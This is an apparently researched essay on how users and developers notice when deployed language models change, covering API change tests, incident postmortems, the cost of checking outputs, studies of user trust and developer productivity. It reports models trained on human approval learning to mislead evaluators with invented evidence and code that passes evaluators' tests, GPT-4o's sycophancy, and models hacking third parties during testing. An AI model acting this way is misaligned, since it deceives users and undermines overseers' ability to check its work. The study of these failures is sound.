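*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test for changes in models served through APIs. The test sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the probabilities the model gave to the most likely tokens. Because these probabilities vary from request to request, the test compares averages. It can detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. Over more than four months, it flagged 37 suspected changes at 189 endpoints, 34 of them in models with public weights and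 none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Chauvin and colleagues asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two did not reply, so the flagged changes remain unexplained and have not been confirmed as updates.

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reveal these probabilities. Their method instead uses the near-ties that make failures hard to replay. It searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first. At temperature zero, an unchanged model keeps switching between the two. After even a slight change to the weights, it usually picks the same one every time, which makes the change easy to detect. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting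 changes. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which Together AI had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a different one with 14 billion.

A provider can hide a change by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests, or by treating test questions differently from ordinary ones. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers both tactics. Passing a test is therefore weak evidence of honesty. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied model equality testing to unofficial resellers and warns against treating a pass as proof.

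These tests also don't show what kind of change occurred. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes between changing how a provider delivers a model and replacing the model under the same name, and the tests flag both. A detected change would give a hospital reason to repeat its trial on 1,000 patients. Otherwise, it might keep citing a trial of a system it no longer uses. *Silent Updates* (2026) raises the same concern about compliance documents, which may describe a different model from the one in service.

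### Users who noticed first

Anthropic's two postmortems describe declines that users reported before the company knew the causes. On August 5, 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server was likely to stay there. Some people therefore had persistently bad sessions while others had none. If each request had been routed at random, a user would have needed 87 requests for an even chance of encountering the fault at least once. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual ones.

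Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread its traffic made the routing error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. On September 12, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared, the company reported in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes.

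Anthropic's own tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still completes the task. One bug was especially hard to reproduce because it made the software discard the most probable next token only occasionally, and only with certain batch sizes and configurations. Its behaviour also depended on which calculations had run just before and whether debugging tools were switched on. A workaround had hidden the bug since December 2024, until engineers removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed. They never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution.

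The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 followed a similar course. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first. One bug, which kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software test. It affected only sessions that had sat idle, so pasting the same request into a new session would not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also obscured the bug, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions. The engineers took over a week to find the cause. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the public build.

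In both cases, the users were right that something had changed. These cases do not show that such complaints are reliable in general, because companies write postmortems about the problems they find. There would be no postmortem for complaints with no fault behind them, or for complaints about a fault that nobody could reproduce.

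## Judging whether an output is good

People can investigate a failure only after someone has recognised it. A crash is obvious, but a wrong diagnosis or a flawed report can look just like a correct one, and the user has to tell them apart.

### The cost of checking

To judge an output, a person needs a standard for what counts as good, the skill to apply it and enough time. Doctors have no agreed standard for sepsis. Someone who orders a Finnish translation without knowing Finnish has a standard but lacks the skill to apply it. A lawyer who knows the language and the law may have only ten minutes to check a forty-page contract.

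Time is often the tightest limit, because people usually delegate work to save time. Suppose a task takes d minutes to do and c minutes to check, the system gets it right with probability p, and the user redoes the task after finding an error. Delegating then takes c + (1 − p)d minutes on average, which is less than d only if

c < pd.

If a system gets an hour-long task right 80% of the time and a person redoes the failures, delegating saves time only when checking takes less than 48 minutes. If checking takes as long as doing the task, delegating never saves time, however good the system is. Some outputs take far less time to check than to produce. For example, anyone can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them. A summary of a long report takes much longer to check, because the only sure way to find out whether it omits something important is to read the report.

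The formula assumes that the user checks everything. In practice, people save time by checking only where they expect errors, but an update can change where the errors occur.

A language model can write fluently whether or not the content is right. Readers can therefore be misled if they save time by judging its output on fluency, a confident tone or a neat layout, which are some indication of how careful a human author was. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, graders rated the reasoning of consultants who used GPT-4 as more coherent even when the recommendation was wrong.

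Sometimes AI saves time for the person using it but leaves someone else to check the output. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-written software, cites data that Faros AI, a software vendor, collected from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. In May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done, but the time spent reviewing proposed changes, the number of bugs per developer and the number of incidents per change had all grown several times faster than their output. The data are observational, so AI may not be the whole cause.

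### Proofs and open-ended work

In mathematics, a program called a proof checker can check a proof written in a formal language. It accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so a reader who cannot follow the argument can still accept the result. Someone has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. The check doesn't depend on which version of a model wrote the proof, or on whether the developer has updated the model since.

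Few AI outputs come with a proof that outsiders can check. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) contrasts an OpenAI system that produced new mathematics with such proofs in the summer of 2026 with systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that hacked third parties during testing that same summer. Taylor, who runs Axiomatic AI, argues that AI's capabilities are growing quickly but the capacity to check AI systems is not.

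Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This is partly because tasks that are easy to check are also easier to train on. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each of many attempts. A program can calculate one for a proof or a piece of code, but not for a choice of research direction, which may take years to prove right or wrong. Models therefore tend to improve fastest on tasks where users least need their own judgement to evaluate the output.

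Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the institute's standard for an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its general index of capabilities.

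Grading open-ended work well takes a lot of effort. Research is usually graded by peer review, which is unreliable. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite those results and try a more thorough test. They gave an AI agent the central question of each of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors grade its answers. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. It did all the engineering without human help, but the graders rejected both papers it wrote, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticized poorly justified experiments, conclusions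 that did not follow from the evidence, and dense writing that made it hard to tell what mattered.

These graders were confident in their verdicts (4 and 5 out of 5), with good reason, because they had spent months on the same questions. But this kind of grading takes an expert days, so there were only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach.

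Automated reviewers had raised many of the same objections while the agent was still working. This suggests that AI could make it easier to check work it cannot yet do well. However, the agent's self-review never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. A reviewer that rejects everything will catch every bad paper, so the experiment does not show that AI reviewers can recognise a good one.

### Training on human approval

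Developers use people's judgements to train models as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the model to produce outputs with higher predicted ratings. The ratings measure whether an answer looks right to the rater, who may be mistaken.

A developer who counts only how many answers people approve cannot tell whether an update made a model more accurate or made its wrong answers more persuasive. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and people approve 54 of the right answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, or 70 in total. One update raises the number of right answers to 70, and people approve 63 of those and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. Another update leaves the number of right answers at 60 but makes the wrong ones more persuasive, so people approve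 21 of them instead of 16. Both updates raise total approvals from 70 to 75.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training can produce the second kind of update. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators, 35 experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and 10 students who knew the programming language had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

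Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the reading questions. One had learned from people's judgements of answers to this kind of question, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. The table shows what changed after training. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
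|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Their error rate also rose much more than their approval rate, which is possible only if they began rejecting more right answers as well as accepting more wrong ones.

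Carelessness does not explain the decline. Evaluators used their full three minutes on the reading task for both the original model and the trained one, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds compared with 540).

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contained contradictions that revealed the error. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

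The way the model was trained explains the programming result. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they observed how people checked programs. Evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the researchers then rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, the model's faulty programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, whereas the original model's typically failed the first. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to depend even more on their tests.

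Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Those models got better at the tasks and misled people far less when they were wrong, so the problem came from the original reward rather than from further training in general.

The experiment shows that training on approval can make errors harder to spot. It doesn't show how often this happens in current products, because its models are now old and had only 7 billion weights, and commercial developers combine many reward signals. Wen and colleagues also kept the time limits fixed. More time would probably have helped the evaluators, though few users spend even ten minutes checking a chat assistant's answer.

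### How sure the model is and how sure it sounds

A convincing wrong answer would do less harm if readers could tell that the model's confidence in it was low. The network computes something like this confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer, but chat products don't usually show it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared this probability with what people believed after reading the answer.

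In the first experiment, 122 people read questions along with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Steyvers and colleagues then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The models' own probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on this measure, while the participants scored 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than guessing, which would score 0.5.

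On the multiple-choice questions, people also believed the models more than they should have. This may be partly because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 got 55% right and PaLM 2 only 50%. Someone used to asking easier questions could reasonably have expected better. But the choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

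The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. People believed long explanations, with a median of between 64 and 115 words depending on the model, more than short ones of 24 to 34 words. They believed short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The extra words did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 0.54 on this with long explanations and 0.57 with none. A developer can therefore raise users' trust in a model by making it wordier, without making it more accurate.

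People believed answers less when the explanation began with "I am not sure", and their judgements improved when such wording matched the model's internal probability.

Most participants had little knowledge they could use to check an explanation. On the multiple-choice questions, they accepted the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those same cases. A specialist would presumably do better.

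The models in these experiments are outdated, but Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models' confidence still exceeds their accuracy on average. They are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest. A reader who took their confidence at face value would therefore go wrong mostly on hard questions, which also take the most skill to check.

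### Developers' estimates of their own speed

Users also have to judge whether a system is helping them. This can be harder than judging a single output, because nobody sees how long the same work would have taken without the system.

METR tested such judgements in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). It recruited 16 developers who had long worked on established open-source projects, and they supplied 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. The developers estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

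The developers were skilled and knew the code well, but their tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On average, they overestimated AI's benefit by about 40 percentage points, so they must have thought it was cutting their time by roughly a fifth when it was slowing them down.

The slowdown was found with the tools of February to June 2025 and should not be applied to current ones. Even at the time, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than that AI slows developers down.

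METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) estimate that tasks now took the original developers 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

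Becker and colleagues consider even these figures unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. The experiment therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, and probably understates the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

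Surveys avoid these problems but rely on the same judgement that proved unreliable in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work instead, the median fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. People can finish much more work without adding much value, for example by building an elaborate dashboard when a simple chart would have been enough.

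The median respondent also thought that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The two groups did different work, and value is not the same as speed, so these results could both be true. But there are other signs of exaggeration. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier findings, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could examine the finished work of only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

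METR's newest design measures speed-up without asking anyone to estimate it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This figure is the gain from using the newer model instead of the older one, not the gain from using AI over working without it. The design also works only because the result can be scored by timing the program, which puts the task on the verifiable side of Kapoor and colleagues' chasm.

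### When users' judgements shape the next update

Errors of judgement matter more when they become training data. Users approve an answer, the developer trains the model to produce more answers like it, and users then approve the new version for the same reasons. For example, Cursor trains its Tab model with a reward that depends on whether programmers accept its suggestions, and programmers can accept code that later fails.

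In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

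OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment, and the post reports no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on collections of prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of people, and the small number of users who got the model seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

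Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend long sessions talking to each new model, had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI went with favourable numbers over the testers' vague unease.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

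Feedback from users helped both to cause the fault and to reveal it, possibly because the two kinds of feedback measured different things. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up is judging one reply, and a single flattering reply can be pleasant and even seem deserved. The pattern becomes obvious only after many replies, or when people compare theirs and find that the model has praised everyone. The expert testers had long sessions, so they were better placed to notice it than someone rating one answer at a time.

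OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its testers' impressions, and block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Someone must still decide which impressions to act on, and testers can be fooled. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few outputs by hand may be persuaded by the same convincing errors as everyone else.

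## How trust follows experience with a system that changes

Each time users find out whether an output was right, they learn a little about the system that produced it. Over months, these results shape how much they trust the system, and they often rely on that trust to decide whether to accept an output that would take too long to check. Researchers studied this process long before chat assistants existed, mostly in cockpits, factories and control rooms.

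### Misuse, disuse and the fit of trust

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". Lee and See give examples of both in *Trust in automation* (2004). The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost the benefit of them.

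Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the monitored condition is. Suppose a monitor detects 99% of cases of a complication and raises a false alarm for 1% of the patients without it. If one patient in 1,000 has the complication, about ten alarms in eleven are false. A nurse who starts ignoring the monitor will be right to ignore most alarms but will miss the real ones. An update that raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% would hardly change the monitor's overall accuracy, but it would cut the share of alarms that are real from 9% to 5%.

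Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. Besides calibration, they use these terms for how well trust fits a system:

- Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. If an update cuts a system's accuracy from 95% to 70% and a doctor's trust barely drops, resolution is poor.
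- Functional specificity is how far trust distinguishes between the system's functions, such as finding fractures and finding tumours.
- Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows the system's current capability instead of its long-run average.

Whether trust stays accurate after an update depends mainly on its temporal specificity, meaning how closely it follows changes in the system over time. Lee and See explain that low temporal specificity acts as a delay, so people's trust still reflects how the system used to behave. In the simulated factories they review, a fault affected trust most strongly right away, and a smaller effect lingered. A statistical model with this kind of inertia accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much operators relied on the automation.

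### Pooling old and new evidence

If a system never changes, there is a standard rule for how much each result should count. Let p₀ be the reliability the user expected at the start, and let S be the weight of that expectation, measured in uses. The user's expected reliability is then

(S·p₀ + successes) ÷ (S + successes + failures).

The initial expectation counts like S earlier uses, of which a share p₀ went well. Someone who starts at 70% with S = 10 should rise to 8/11, or 73%, after one success and fall to 7/11, or 64%, after one failure.

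Under this rule, result number t changes the estimate by

(result − current estimate) ÷ (S + t),

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. At an estimate of 90%, a failure therefore moves it nine times as far as a success. But after 100 uses, even a failure moves it by less than a point.

The rule assumes that old and new results describe the same system, and an update can make that false. Suppose a diagnostic system was right in 90 of 100 uses before an update and 5 of 10 after it. If the initial expectation is too weak to matter, pooling all the results gives 95/110, or 86%, while the new results alone give 50%.

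Neither figure is safe to use. With only ten results, five successes are compatible with a reliability of anywhere from about 19% to 81%. But a system that was still right 90% of the time would fail five or more times in only about one in 600 sets of ten, so the pooled figure is hard to defend.

A compromise is to keep the old record but give it less weight. If the doctor counts the 100 old uses as ten, then p₀ is 0.9, S is 10, and the estimate is (9 + 5)/20, or 70%. The right weight depends on how similar the two versions are. On the same mix of cases, a new version with a compatibility score of 0.98 must get at least 0.9 × 0.98, or 88%, of cases right. A score of 0.5 guarantees only 45%. Users rarely know the score, so they must guess how much of their experience still applies.

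A user who pools results from both versions will eventually correct the error, but the most experienced users take the longest. If the new version stays at 50%, someone with 100 old uses needs about 34 new ones before the pooled estimate falls below 80%, while someone with 1,000 old uses and the same success rate needs about 334. Until then, each answer accepted from the new version would lose an average of 6 cents in the Marvin game, where the break-even point was 80%.

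Recovery from a bad record can take even longer. If the old version was right in 50 of 100 uses and the new one is right 95% of the time, the pooled estimate needs about 200 new results to reach 80%. A user who has given up on the system won't collect them. Lee and See note that operators can watch some automation without relying on it, such as a display that highlights possible targets. But an operator who runs a pump by hand can't observe how well the automatic controller would run it. Lee and See suggest that this may be one reason trust does not fully recover when automation improves.

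### Learning at the right speed

A user can also let old results fade. The delta rule, a standard model of learning, moves the estimate by a fixed fraction α of each surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α(result − old estimate).

With α = 0.1, the old estimate keeps only 35% of its weight after ten new results. In the worked case, the user's estimate would fall from 90% to about 64%, depending somewhat on the order of successes and failures. The drawback is that the estimate never settles, even if the system stays at 90%. Its standard deviation would then be about 7 points, compared with 3 points for a plain average of 100 results. A higher α suits a system that changes more often.

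People can adjust their learning rate, α, to suit their surroundings. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues had 18 people repeatedly guess whether blue or green would pay out. In a stable phase of 120 rounds, blue was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 rounds, the better colour was correct 80% of the time but switched every 30 or 40 rounds. Half the participants had the stable phase first, and half had the volatile phase first. In both groups, new outcomes influenced choices more in the volatile phase, and participants' average learning rates came close to those of an ideal learner that inferred the volatility from the outcomes.

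Those participants knew that recent outcomes were what mattered, and they went through several switches in one sitting. Someone who uses a product with one or two updates a year has far fewer chances to learn how often it changes.

*Functional brain network reconfiguration during learning in a dynamic environment* gives a formula for adjusting the learning rate after each outcome:

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ.

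Here Ω is the probability that a change has just happened, and τ reflects how unsure the learner already was. If Ω is 1, then α is 1, and the learner throws out the old estimate. Participants in that experiment predicted where a falling bag would land, so a single bag that landed far from the predicted spot was strong evidence of a change.

Right and wrong answers carry much less information, because even a good system is sometimes wrong. Suppose a user thinks there is one chance in 100 that an update has just cut the system's reliability from 90% to 50%. The worse version is five times as likely to fail on any given use. One failure raises the probability of a change to only 5%, two in a row raise it to 20%, and three raise it to 56%. If the user had heard about an update and started at one chance in 10, two failures would raise the probability to 74%. Knowing when an update happened can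 therefore help the user detect a drop in reliability after fewer failures.

Few people calculate anything like this, but they may not need to. In *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems*, Wilson, Nassar and Gold (2013) found that a mixture of a few delta rules approximates the ideal solution and matches how people perform.

A similar model works for judgements about automation. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) analysed data from 240 students who classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. The adviser's reliability shifted without warning in most versions of the experiment, in one case from 90% to 30% and back. After every ship, the students saw whether the adviser had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

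Strickland and colleagues compared eight models of how the students formed these estimates. Among students whose data clearly favoured one model, the pooling rule, which gives all past results equal weight, fit best for at most 9% in any version of the experiment. The best model overall combined a slow delta rule with a fast one. In this model, the student normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold.

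In one version, the average slow rate was 0.03, the average fast rate 0.35 and the average threshold 0.31. Take a student with these values whose two estimates both stand at 90%:

| Latest result | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Estimate the student reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 87% | 59% | 87% |
| Second failure | 85% | 38% | 38% |
| Success | 85% | 60% | 85% |

The model can therefore produce both inertia and sudden swings in the same person. Real estimates would be less tidy, because the values are averages and the model also includes random noise. People also differed considerably. In the version where reliability dipped only from 90% to 70% before recovering, a model with no learning best described nearly half of the students with clear results, possibly because those students were not trying to learn.

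People may also see change where there is none. According to *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning*, people tend to assume by default that their surroundings can change abruptly, even when they are stable. This assumption makes people's estimates of a fixed system noisier than necessary, but it is fairly accurate for a product that its developer updates without notice.

### Reports that do not move

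Other evidence suggests that people learn too slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 American adults used a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures. The researchers scripted its answers so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. Each person did ten rounds of each task. In every round, they chose whether to let the AI answer, saw whether it was right, and estimated the chance that it would be right next time.

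Biswas and colleagues compared these estimates with the pooling rule, which was appropriate because the AI's reliability stayed constant within each task. To find each person's S, they asked what the person would believe if the AI's next answer turned out to be right, and what they would believe if it turned out to be wrong. Under the rule, the two answers differ by 1/(S + 1). Someone who expects to go from 70% to either 73% or 63% therefore has an S of 9. For the most part, then, the benchmark held people to their own account of how readily they would change their minds. (When the answers were unusable, the main analysis often set S to 10.)

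People's estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribed. The slope of actual changes against prescribed ones was 0.494, where 1 would be a perfect match. It was 0.52 when the researchers used only answers that passed their strictest checks.

The average hides how many reports did not change after feedback. A reanalysis in *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) put the share at 67.3%. Among the reports that did change, the slope was 0.949.

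A person's belief can change while their report stays the same, so the reports don't establish that people either ignore feedback or learn from it almost perfectly. Suppose a participant's belief rises by 2 points after each of three successes, but the participant moves the slider only when the change reaches 5 points. The first two reports stay the same, and the third jumps by 6, three times as much as the belief rose in that round. Selecting only the reports that moved can therefore make people look more responsive than they are. For this reason, Biswas and colleagues treat the 0.949 as a description of the reports, not as a measure of how people learn.

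Some participants never changed their reported estimates over 30 rounds, even though the results they saw were as surprising as everyone else's. Their final estimates were off from the AI's actual accuracy by an average of 29.5 points, compared with 21.1 points for the others. They may have stopped learning from the results, or they may have lost interest in moving the slider.

The slider's design can also affect the estimates people give. Strickland and colleagues describe a dispute over earlier experiments in which the slider stayed at the person's last answer. Critics argued that this discouraged small changes and produced the sudden jumps that other researchers had taken for a feature of human learning. In the ship experiments, the slider reset to 50% each time, so people could not repeat their last estimate by doing nothing.

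Participants' reported beliefs did have some bearing on their behavior. Those who thought the AI was more accurate were more likely to let it answer, while those more confident in themselves were less likely to, even when they rated the AI equally highly. (In Wang and Yin's experiment, by contrast, acceptance of advice did not reliably follow changes in stated trust.) Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid that also suggests self-confidence matters. After the aid made errors, drivers lost more trust in it in a city they knew well than in an unfamiliar one.

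### What carries over from one task to another

An update may change how well a system does one task without affecting the others, so users also have to decide how much a new failure should lower their expectations for other tasks. Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues carried their beliefs from one task to the next. Each additional 10 points in a participant's estimate at the end of one task went with an estimate about 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next.

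Biswas and colleagues count this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated, but that seems too strict. The participants knew they were dealing with the same AI and could not have known that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each task. Some carry-over would be sensible for anyone who thinks a system that is good at one task tends to be good at others.

Operators in the factory simulations made sharper distinctions. A fault in one automatic controller did not reduce their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Each controller was a separate device with its own job, whereas a chat assistant presents everything it does through one text box. This may explain why the results differ, though no experiment described here compares the two directly.

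### First impressions, failures and recovery

Early experience with automation has a lasting effect on how much people trust it. Lee and See report that when automation starts out unreliable, people trust it and use it less, even after it improves. Trust stays higher if reliability starts high and then declines.

This is hard to reconcile with the ship experiments, in which recent results had a strong influence. The results may differ partly because the students always learned whether the adviser was right, even when they rejected its advice. Outside such experiments, people who dislike an early version may stop using the product, so later versions can't change their minds. If a developer releases a weak version and improves it a month later, the people it most needs to persuade may already have left.

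Lee and See also conclude that trust depends heavily on a system's worst behaviour. A stronger reaction to failures is not necessarily a bias. When the estimate is 90%, the pooling rule itself gives a failure nine times the effect of a success. Biswas and colleagues took account of how surprising each result was and still found that a success was somewhat less likely than a failure to change people's reports. They caution that some people may already have been near the top of the scale, with little room to move up.

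Trust also depends on the type of failure. In one line of research that Lee and See review, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error did. People will even rely on faulty automation if they know what the fault is. An update that changes where errors occur can therefore reduce trust, even if it makes errors less frequent.

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how people's trust recovers after a short run of bad answers. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were correct. The researchers made up the questions so that nobody could already know the answers or look them up.

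For one group, the AI's confidence was a useful guide throughout. For another, it was useful for the first ten questions, but the AI then gave five wrong answers with a stated confidence of 70% to 100%. Its confidence was useful again for the last 45 questions. On average, the second group bet about 5 cents per question, compared with 7 cents in the first group. They also judged 78% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 89% in the first group.

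A further experiment varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Total winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 188 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 193 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 158 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 147 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 118 cents |

The effect of a single error was too small to distinguish from chance. After five errors, bets were no higher after question 40 than before it, so this group showed no sign of recovering. More than five errors did not lower bets further but did reduce winnings.

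Some of this caution was reasonable, because the AI's confidence had been misleading and could be again. But the bets were lower than this risk justified. A correct judgement won as much as an incorrect one lost, so anyone interested only in money should have bet the full 10 cents whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong. The bets therefore seem to reflect how wary people felt as much as how reliable they thought the AI was.

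The opposite fault, in which the AI gave five right answers with low confidence, had less effect on bets but reduced winnings nearly as much. Those players won 4.2 cents per question afterwards, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 with neither fault.

Confident errors in one subject also lowered people's trust in the other. When the errors were all in mathematics or all in trivia, people bet less on both kinds of question, but the drop was nearly twice as large for the kind with the errors.

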